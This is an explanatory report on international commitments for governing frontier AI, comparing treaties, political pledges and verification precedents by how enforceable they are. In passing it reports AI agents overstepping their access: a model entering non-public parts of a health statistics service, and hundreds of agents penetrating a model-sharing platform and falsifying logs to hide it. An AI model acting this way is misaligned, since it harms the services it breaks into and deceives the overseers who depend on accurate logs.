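# International cooperation commitments for governing frontier AI, and how strongly they can be enforced

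## What makes an international commitment strong or weak?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. The term is narrower than "advanced AI", which Villalobos and Maas use in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* to cover specialised systems as well, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. An agreement between states on frontier AI is a promise about how they will develop, supervise or disclose these systems. Such promises vary greatly in strength, from exchanging views once a year to letting foreign inspectors into a data centre and accepting a penalty if they find a violation.

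States have several reasons to want such agreements. Baker (2024) argues in *International law and advanced AI* that harm from misuse or malfunction is unlikely to stay inside the country where a company built the system, so domestic regulation alone will probably not be enough. Poor security in one country can also endanger others, because thieves or rival governments may steal a model's weights, the numerical parameters of a trained system. A government that slows its own developers for safety will also want assurance that its rivals are doing the same. Governments already pool evidence on the risks. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the scientific review *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), but nominating a member does not commit a government to anything about its own conduct.

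### Treaties, parties and non-binding instruments

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or a "charter" can be a treaty. A state becomes a party once it has consented to be bound, often by ratification, and the treaty is in force for it. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that stays outside has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents to them. This last rule is especially important for frontier AI because the leading developers are in a small number of countries, and if one of those countries declines to join an agreement, the agreement does not affect its companies.

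A non-binding instrument is a text that states adopt without intending to create legal obligations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as the best-known example. The Act's participants signalled their intent by specifying that nobody could register it with the United Nations as a treaty. Where states give no such signal, lawyers presume that a significant agreement is binding. Binding and non-binding texts can be hard to tell apart, and the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies and develops international law, is still working out which indicators separate them. Its members were discussing the question in 2025, and in June 2026 Fife (2026), speaking for its drafting committee, presented five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements. Most international texts on AI are non-binding. The first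 binding ones, among them the Council of Europe's AI convention, date only from 2024.

### From a question to a penalty

When one state suspects another of breaking an agreement, the case can go through up to six steps, depending on the treaty. The first is information, from routine reports or answers to ordinary requests. The second is a clarification request, a formal question about the suspected breach that usually has a deadline. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the suspicious state can demand a consultation, which is a meeting to discuss the concern. The fourth step is fact-finding through documents, interviews or visits. Its most intrusive form is the challenge inspection, which one party demands at short notice on another party's territory. A court, panel, council or other body may then find that a breach occurred; a treaty procedure that ends in such a finding is a dispute mechanism.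 The last step is the consequence, such as losing rights under the treaty.

Enforcement strength is how far a mechanism can establish a breach and impose consequences for it without the accused state's consent. General cooperation commitments are promises to share information, answer questions or consult, with no measurable limit or standing inspection system behind them. They tend to go no further than these steps, which all depend on the accused state's cooperation, or at least its willingness to turn up. Sector-specific safeguards are standing systems of declarations, monitoring, inspection or audit for one technology or industry, as in nuclear inspection. They can go further because they provide verification, the methods by which parties check whether others keep an agreement.

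### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues offer a vocabulary for taking such mechanisms apart. They describe international arrangements as more or less "legalized" along three dimensions:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds a state, and so exposes its conduct to the rules, procedures and arguments of international law.
- Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct that it requires, authorises or forbids.
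- Delegation is how far states hand power over the agreement to outsiders such as courts, arbitrators or international organisations, which may put the rules into practice, settle what they mean, judge disputes and sometimes add new ones.

Obligation, precision and delegation are each a matter of degree, and each can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise but creates no legal obligation and delegates little.

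A formally binding treaty can still demand very little. Abbott and colleagues describe several ways that drafters soften obligations. The Framework Convention on Climate Change requires states to act on emissions, but only after considering their own development priorities and circumstances. The charter of the International Monetary Fund obliges members to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

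Vague wording also weakens a commitment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", and many agreements call on states to "consult" without specifying a procedure. Some provisions are so general that nobody can assess compliance. How much this matters depends on who interprets the text. European competition law began with broad standards, which courts and officials developed into detailed rules. Most areas of international relations have no comparable institutions, so the states bound by a vague rule interpret it themselves.

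A precise commitment may not constrain behavior either. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" may slow drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour more than a limit of 55 would. A threshold for training compute, the computing power used to build a model, could fail in the same way if it were set above what any developer uses.

Delegation varies along two scales. For disputes, it rises from purely political bargaining through mediation and non-binding arbitration to binding arbitration and courts. For implementation, it rises from only a forum for negotiation, through confidential and then public monitoring, to binding regulations with central enforcement. Greater precision can also mean less delegation. *The Concept of Legalization* counts a precise rule as more legalized, but *The Concept of International Delegation* observes that precision may indicate a low level of delegation.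 At the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court, for example, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each offence to keep the court's authority narrow.

The three dimensions describe the form of a commitment, not whether states comply with it. Abbott and colleagues also do not treat more legalization as better. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states often prefer softer arrangements, which usually arise where norms are contested and governments guard their autonomy. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. Soft arrangements can become harder over time. For example, the ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding but vague convention and added precise rules two years later.

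### Six questions to ask of a mechanism

An overall score for delegation leaves out details that matter to an accuser, such as whether the accused can stop a case from starting. Splitting the three dimensions into six questions makes those details visible.

1. Is it binding? This is the obligation dimension, and the verb matters as much as the type of document.
2. Does it have a trigger and a deadline? Both belong to precision. A trigger is the event that sets a duty in motion, and without a deadline it is hard to say when delay becomes a breach.
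3. Can the accused block it? A state may do so with a vote or a veto, by refusing a court's jurisdiction, or by turning inspectors away at the gate.
4. Who may establish facts? It may be the accused alone, the accuser with its own intelligence, or an independent inspectorate.
5. Who decides whether a breach occurred? This question and the two before it all divide up delegation.
6. What follows a breach? Obligation matters here, because only a binding rule opens the way to legal remedies, and so does delegation, because some bodies can impose or authorise a penalty.

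### What the law supplies when a treaty is silent

Few agreements settle all six points, and general international law settles some of the rest. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith and doesn't let them use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. For example, if a government promises in a treaty that a company will report, and the company doesn't, the government is in breach even if it had no statutory power to make the company report.

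The law of state responsibility determines the consequences of a breach. Its main text, the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), is a set of articles annexed to a UN General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. The Commission presents it as both codification and "progressive development" of the law. A state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is difficult for frontier AI because private companies build most of the leading systems. The conduct of ministries and other state organs counts as the state's own, but a company's conduct generally counts only if the company exercises governmental authority, acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Baker would address this by obliging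 governments to implement the agreement through domestic law. A government that then fails to regulate its companies is responsible for its own omission, even if it doesn't control them. It is less settled how much care states owe when no treaty specifies it, and in 2026 the Commission listed a first report on due diligence among its documents.

A responsible state must stop the wrongful act and make full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or acknowledging the breach. An injured state can demand this. Other states can too, if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group to which they belong. Suppose the demand fails. The injured state may then take countermeasures, otherwise unlawful acts by which it withholds something that it owes the responsible state, in order to bring that state back into compliance. The conditions are strict:

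- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights.
- The measures must be proportionate to the injury, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve the threat or use of force, or touch fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or the inviolability of diplomats.
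- They must stop once the responsible state complies. They must also pause if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides.

A state injured by a breach of an AI agreement could respond by suspending a different kind of obligation, such as one on trade. But it acts on its own assessment of whether a breach occurred, and the International Law Commission (2001) warns in its draft commentary on countermeasures that a state may incur responsibility itself if that assessment is wrong. The Commission also distinguishes countermeasures from retorsion, which is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid. Halting exports of AI chips would be retorsion unless an agreement protects that trade, in which case the halt would need to be justified as a countermeasure.

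It remains controversial whether a state that has not itself been injured may take countermeasures, and the 2001 articles leave the question open. This matters for AI because a concealed dangerous model may not injure any particular state until something goes wrong. In July 2026 the International Law Commission took up a related topic, the obligations that states owe to the international community as a whole.

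The other default remedy is suspension of the treaty itself. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this only for a material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Systematic concealment might qualify, but one late report hardly would. If a treaty has only two parties, the other party may suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the other parties may suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may also suspend the treaty between itself and the state in breach. Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as one state's cheating on a shared limit could do.

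The procedure for suspension is slow. The complaining party must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation, in which a third party helps them towards agreement. Suspension releases the parties from the obligation for the time being, whereas a countermeasure leaves the obligation in place and excuses the failure to perform it. Suspension is an awkward remedy for a safety agreement, because the injured states respond to one state's secrecy by ceasing to report to that state, or to anyone.

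General international law therefore sets out the consequences of a breach but has very few rules on who establishes the facts or who decides the dispute. According to the commentary on countermeasures, the 2001 articles cannot create compulsory dispute settlement, so states have to agree to it themselves.

### One promise, drafted twice

Baker suggests that states could adopt a mandatory warning system for models that reach certain capability thresholds. Even in a binding treaty, a weak version of that promise might read: "The parties shall endeavour to share, as appropriate and with due regard to national security, information on AI capabilities of concern."

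The strong version requires each party to make its developers test every frontier model against thresholds in an annex, and to notify a secretariat within seven days when a model crosses one. A party that doubts another's compliance may demand an answer within ten days and then an inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the parties vote against it. Independent experts decide within sixty days of the inspection whether a breach occurred. A party in breach may not import listed AI chips from the others until it complies.

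Suppose a company in state B trains a model that crosses a threshold, B does not disclose this, and state A learns of it from a former employee.

| Question | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | In form, but only as a duty to "endeavour" | Yes |
| Does it have a trigger and a deadline? | Neither | A model crosses a listed threshold; seven days |
| Can B block it? | Yes, by citing national security | Not without the votes of most other parties |
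| Who may establish facts? | B, if it chooses to answer | The secretariat's inspectors |
| Who decides? | Nobody; A and B each keep their own view | Independent experts, within sixty days |
| What follows a breach? | Only what general law allows | No chip imports from other parties until B complies |

Under the weak version, A can ask for disclosure, and B can reply that it considered the matter and judged disclosure inappropriate, which may well be correct in law. If A then suspends a trade obligation as a countermeasure, it risks being the only state in breach, so in practice A is limited to retorsion and public criticism. Under the strong version, B is in breach if the model crossed the threshold and B is still silent after the seventh day. A can check whether the model crossed the threshold without relying on B's goodwill. B also cannot excuse itself by blaming the company, because B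 itself has the duty to make developers test and to notify.

The strong version also has weaknesses. If the tests in the annex miss a dangerous capability, the seven-day period never begins, so the parties would have to keep revising the thresholds as models improve. Governments would also have to admit inspectors to some of their most valuable companies, so many of them would probably prefer the weaker version. And if the drafters copied the withdrawal clause common in arms control treaties, B could decide for itself that its supreme interests were at stake and leave. The drafters would at least want a notice period longer than the inspection and the experts' sixty days combined, so that the finding arrives while B is still a party.

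## What have states already promised each other about frontier AI?

States have made promises to each other about AI through five main channels: a Council of Europe convention, a pair of US and Chinese announcements, digital trade agreements, a network of government testing institutes, and a UN resolution that created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. Most of these cover AI in general, so their relevance to frontier AI depends on their scope and exclusions.

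### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The text is written to be legally binding, but the convention does not bind anyone yet.

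The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The Council of Europe already calls the EU the convention's first party, though strictly the EU will become a party only when the convention enters into force.

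The United States signed the convention on the first day but has only the minimal duty of a signatory until it ratifies. China has not signed. Because it took no part in the drafting, it could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation, and with the consent of every party.

The convention's rule on private actors is especially important for frontier AI. A party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's object and purpose. It declares whether it will do so by extending the convention's principles and obligations to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may amend the declaration at any time. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database differ. Norway extends the principles and obligations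 to companies, Ukraine promises unspecified other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act for companies that market or use AI systems in the EU. Two parties could therefore have quite different duties regarding the same model.

Article 3 also contains three exclusions:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and its own democratic institutions.
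- National defence is outside the scope entirely.
- The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exclusion is awkward for frontier AI because a model can cause trouble while its developer is still training or testing it. For example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia has not signed the convention, but if both countries were parties, the US government could argue that the exclusion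 applied because the developer had not yet released the system. Australia could reply that an exercise in which a model enters a health service plainly has the potential to interfere with privacy. Both readings seem to fit the text, and the convention gives nobody the power to choose between them.

The research exclusion has an exception for the duty to exchange information in Article 25, which expressly includes risks that "have arisen in research contexts". So parties are supposed to tell each other about dangers they discover in unreleased systems, even though most of the convention doesn't apply to those systems. The national security exclusion has no such exception, so a government that regards a model's cyber capabilities as a security matter can withhold the information other parties would most want.

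Each party to the convention must report to the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives, within two years of becoming a party and "periodically thereafter". If the convention entered into force in April 2027, the first reports would be due by April 2029, which is a long time in the development of frontier AI. The reports describe what a government has done to apply the convention to public bodies and companies, but they need not mention any particular model, test result or incident. The Conference sets their format under its rules of procedure, which it adopts by consensus, so one party can block rules that would lead to a demanding format.

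The cooperation duties in Article 25 get weaker as they get closer to preventing harm. The parties "shall co-operate" in realising the convention's purpose and "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they are only "encouraged" to strengthen cooperation to prevent and mitigate risks. A party worried about a specific model has no right to demand an answer from another party, and there is no deadline after which failing to reply would be a breach.

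The firmest duty in this part of the convention is domestic. Article 26 requires each party to establish or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance, and to ensure that it is independent and impartial and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Other parties could probably tell if a government had created no such body or had given it no staff. But the article does not require the body to share its findings with other governments.

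**Disputes and consequences.** If two parties disagree about what the convention means or whether one of them has complied, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice", which could include arbitration if both agree. The Conference of the Parties can also facilitate a "friendly settlement" and make recommendations on interpretation. But a single party cannot be sure of getting a meeting. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference when necessary, and has to do so only if a majority of the parties or the organisation's Committee of Ministers asks.

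The only real sanction in the follow-up chapter is that the Conference may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership for serious violations of the organisation's basic principles. A similar rule covers parties that were never members. Neither rule punishes a breach of the convention's rules on AI. A party that conceals a dangerous model keeps all its rights under the convention, so the other parties would have to rely on the general law of countermeasures and suspension.

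The convention does leave room for stronger commitments. Its preamble describes it as a framework that "may be supplemented by further instruments", which is how the ozone regime acquired its precise rules. Changing the convention itself would be harder, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A supplementary agreement on frontier models would inherit the exclusions in Article 3 unless it addressed them.

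### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so even a modest promise between the two could cover more frontier AI than an agreement among many other countries. Officials from both governments met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration, mainly because of how it was staffed.

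The current effort began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their Washington summit in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

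Each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both, and they match almost clause for clause. The White House wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue and that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese government wrote that they agreed to establish it and that the exchange would take place "in" November. The White House text refers throughout to "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

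The White House seems to use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump wants the term in all US documents because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. In AI research, however, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, so an incident channel for superintelligence could in principle cover nothing that exists today. The White House says the leaders agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese foreign ministry was more guarded, saying it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The difference is probably harmless as long as both sides mean AI in general, but neither statement defines its term.

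Neither statement suggests that the two governments meant to create legal obligations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each government warn the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its own models. Even as a political promise, agreeing to set up the channel is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to give those warnings. Just before the November summit, EconoTimes noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert.

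In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several analysts suggest what might count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and favours alerting both leaders quickly if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

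These thresholds would give different results in a real case. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If they had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Triolo's trigger would have required a call to Beijing as soon as the US government knew. Chan's would have required one only if the government judged the harm serious. Neither threshold would help if the government did not know about the intrusion, and Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents.

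The channel could still be useful without enforcement. Christopher LaRoche worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could mistake the other's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A government whose agents have escaped has its own reasons to prevent that mistake, so it may well warn the other country voluntarily. Its incentive is much weaker when the incident is still secret, or when the warning would reveal how capable its best model is. A government is therefore most likely to give warning after an intrusion that the other side is about to discover anyway.

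Trump and Xi discussed AI, among other subjects, when they met on 19 November in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Korea Times had taken the promised exchange to mean this meeting, and it may have been right. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue, or whether the channel has opened.

The US and Chinese leaders made some new promises, none of them detailed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would look like, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.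 Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The most specific result, known from Bessent's account, concerns military AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that in the same interview he described the agreement as ruling out any "major military operation" without human involvement. Software that selected and struck a single target without human approval would break the first version of the promise but perhaps not the second. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according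 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no published wording to show which version the leaders agreed to. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed.

The United States can put pressure on China by restricting its access to advanced AI chips, but it is already doing so for another purpose. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened these restrictions, which also cover chips in overseas data centres from which Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent presents the US technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Nothing in the public statements links chip access to the AI promises. If the United States restricts chips however well China behaves, the threat of restrictions gives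 China little reason to behave well, and being open about an incident would not improve its access to chips.

More ambitious commitments look distant. At the APEC summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Chan told AFP before the meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. That may be too pessimistic, since the two governments could still define an incident and name a duty officer without conceding anything about chips or regulation.

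### AI articles in digital trade agreements

Trade negotiators have also written AI into binding treaties. An early example is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and South Korea later joined. In Article 8.2, the parties "recognise" the importance of ethical and governance frameworks for AI. They "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of such frameworks, and "shall endeavour" to take into account internationally recognised principles such as transparency and fairness.

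The same agreement is much firmer on other subjects. For example, it bars parties from imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions between them, and a government that charges such a duty has clearly broken the rule. A breach of the AI provision is harder to show, because a government that has held a workshop on AI ethics can plausibly claim to have endeavoured to promote a framework, even if it never adopts one.

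The agreement also has a dispute mechanism that runs from consultation and mediation to an arbitral tribunal. An annex exempts several sensitive articles from it, including those on cross-border data transfers and the location of computing facilities, but not the AI article. A party could therefore in principle take a complaint about AI governance to a tribunal without the other party's permission, which neither the Council of Europe convention nor the US–China arrangement allows. But the AI article asks for so little that the complaint would probably fail unless the accused government had done nothing at all. That may be why the drafters were comfortable leaving the article open to disputes.

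Even a successful complaint would have little to do with frontier risks. The article is about helping businesses adopt trustworthy AI across borders, and it creates no duty to test a model, report an incident or share a safety finding. The United States is not a party. Negotiators who wanted a stronger AI clause could borrow the dispute procedure nearly unchanged, but they would have to write a new obligation.

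### The institutes' network and the UN bodies

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test advanced AI systems. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from nine countries and the EU, and took its current name in December 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom were founding members, but China was not. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025. They have more technical expertise than most of the diplomats who would negotiate an agreement, and shared methods would help governments trust each other's test results. But membership does not give an institute the right to inspect a model in another country, or require it to share what it finds at home.

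The UN General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in a yearly report, which is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and other participants discuss that evidence and compare their approaches. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies are open to far more countries than the institutes' network, but their mandate covers only non-military AI. The panel can warn that a type of system is dangerous, but it has no power to investigate whether a government is allowing a company to build one.

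The table below applies the six questions to each instrument. The trade column covers the AI article of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, and the convention column assumes the convention is in force.

| Question | Council of Europe convention | US–China dialogue and channel | Trade agreement's AI article | Institutes' network | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, for states that ratify | Apparently only politically | Yes, but only as a duty to "endeavour" | No | No duties on states to disclose or limit anything |
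| Does it have a trigger and a deadline? | First report within two years; none for sharing information | An "incident", which neither side has defined; no deadline | Neither | Neither | A yearly report by the panel, with no deadline for states |
| Can the accused block it? | Yes, by citing national security or refusing arbitration | Yes, by staying silent | It cannot veto a tribunal, but the wording gives it an easy defence | Yes, by not taking part | There is no procedure against a state to block |
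| Who may establish facts? | Each party's own oversight body | Each government, about its own models | The tribunal, in a dispute | Institutes, where they have access to a model | The panel, from existing research only |
| Who decides whether a breach occurred? | Nobody, unless both sides agree on a judge | Nobody | The tribunal | Nobody | Nobody |
| What follows a breach? | Only what general law allows | Political reaction | A ruling, in the unlikely event that the complaint succeeds | Nothing beyond a loss of trust | Nothing beyond public criticism |

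## What can a right to request information deliver?

None of the AI instruments lets one government demand an answer from another by a fixed date. Some older agreements on chemical weapons, troop movements and disease do, and a convention on nuclear accidents comes close. Governments have used several of these agreements in serious disputes.

An information duty has four parts: what a state must disclose unprompted, who may request other information, the deadline, and what happens if the state does not respond. The table shows these parts for four agreements between states and for the EU's AI Act, under which the requests go to companies.

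| Instrument | What must the state or company volunteer? | Who may ask? | Time to reply | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Declarations of chemical weapons and relevant facilities | Any party, directly or through the Executive Council | 10 days | No penalty, but the asker can take the case further |
| Vienna Document (2011 version) | Large military exercises, normally 42 days ahead | Any participating state with a security concern | 48 hours | No penalty, but the asker can demand a meeting |
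| International Health Regulations (2005) | Events that may become an international emergency, within 24 hours of assessing them | The World Health Organization (WHO) | 24 hours for a first reply | WHO may share what it knows with other states |
| Early Notification Convention (1986) | Nuclear accidents that could spread significant radiation abroad, "forthwith" | Affected states | "Promptly" | No penalty |
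| EU AI Act (2024) | Serious incidents with the most capable models, "without undue delay" | The European Commission | Set in each request | A fine |

### Ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a party two ways to seek clarification from another. Under paragraph 2, it can ask the other party directly. Under paragraph 4, it can ask the Executive Council, the governing body of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to obtain the answer. Either way, the party questioned has ten days to respond. Paragraph 2 also requires the reply to address the "doubt or concern raised" and explain how the information resolves the matter, according to the text Russia quoted in a note circulated by the OPCW (2021). But nobody is responsible for deciding whether a reply meets these requirements.

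The best-documented use concerns Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who fell ill in August 2020 after what several laboratories identified as nerve agent poisoning. In October 2021, 45 states led by the United Kingdom sent Russia four questions under paragraph 2. They asked, among other things, what steps Russia had taken to investigate (Quinn (2021), *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Russia replied within two days, but according to the British delegation, the reply "made no attempt to answer the four questions" (OPCW's *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2021)).

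On 7 October Russia also sent its own questions to France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom under the same paragraph. It asked for the exact composition of the substance and the name of a person who had supposedly accompanied Navalny on his medical flight to Berlin. The four governments answered on 18 October. In the OPCW's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021), Russia accepted that the answers were on time but dismissed them as "bereft of substance". Germany had replied that Russia already had what it needed to open an investigation, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021).

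Both sides met the deadline, and each considered the other's reply worthless. Meier and Kelle (2021) described Russia's response as tit-for-tat and saw "only bad options" for Western governments afterwards. An opinion article in The Hill, *Putting chemical weapons questions to Russia backfired* (2021), blamed the questions, which it called weak. Sharper questions might have made the evasion more obvious, but the same government would have answered them, and there would still have been no one to rule on its answers.

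Russia complained that Germany had insisted on removing the formula from the OPCW's published report and then referred Russia to the OPCW. There are good reasons not to publish the formula for a nerve agent, but withholding it also allowed Russia to say that its accusers were hiding evidence. A government that accuses another of harbouring a dangerous AI model could face the same problem if its proof came from a method for breaking the model's safeguards.

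Five European states tried the other route, paragraph 4, in 2026. On 14 February, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a rare neurotoxin. Russia rejected this in a formal note within days, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). The five states' request went out with a note dated 5 March, and Russia's answer is dated 13 March, as the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation with Reference to NV/ODG-802/26* (2026) records. Germany told the Council that the poisoning pointed to a second, undeclared Russian weapons programme (OPCW, 2026).

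The advantage of paragraph 4 is that it provides further steps if the answer is poor. The requesting state can ask for more clarification, the Council can have experts examine the available information, and after 60 days without a resolution the requesting state can seek a special session of all the parties. But the experts work only from existing information, so getting new evidence from inside the accused state requires an inspection.

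### Silence under the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is a politically binding set of military transparency measures among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A state concerned about "unusual and unscheduled" military activity can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

Ukraine used this right in April 2021, when Russia was massing troops near the border. It received no explanation that satisfied it and then demanded a meeting. Ukraine asked again on 11 February 2022. Two days later its foreign minister said that Russia had not replied, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

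Russia's silence was a weak warning, because Russia had also been uncooperative in 2021 and no full-scale invasion followed that spring. When a state routinely evades questions, one more evasion reveals little, so Ukraine and its partners had to judge the threat from satellite images and intelligence. The 48-hour deadline did not slow Russia's preparations, but it did put the refusal on record quickly, which may have helped Ukraine to persuade other governments.

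### When an international body asks

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO requests the information, so no government has to accuse another. WHO may also ask the state concerned to verify reports from the press or other unofficial sources. The state then has 24 hours to send an initial reply or an acknowledgement, along with whatever public health information it has.

The early days of COVID-19 tested this procedure. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a statement by the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, reporting 44 cases. The reply took about two days instead of one, but the gaps in its content mattered more. A laboratory in Shanghai published the virus's genome only on 11 January, and Chinese authorities did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people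 until 20 January. WHO had no right to send a team to Wuhan to investigate.

Governments hesitate to report honestly mainly because other countries may respond with travel and trade restrictions, and the Regulations cannot remove that risk either. An AI agreement would have a similar problem if a government expected to lose access to chips or foreign customers after reporting an incident.

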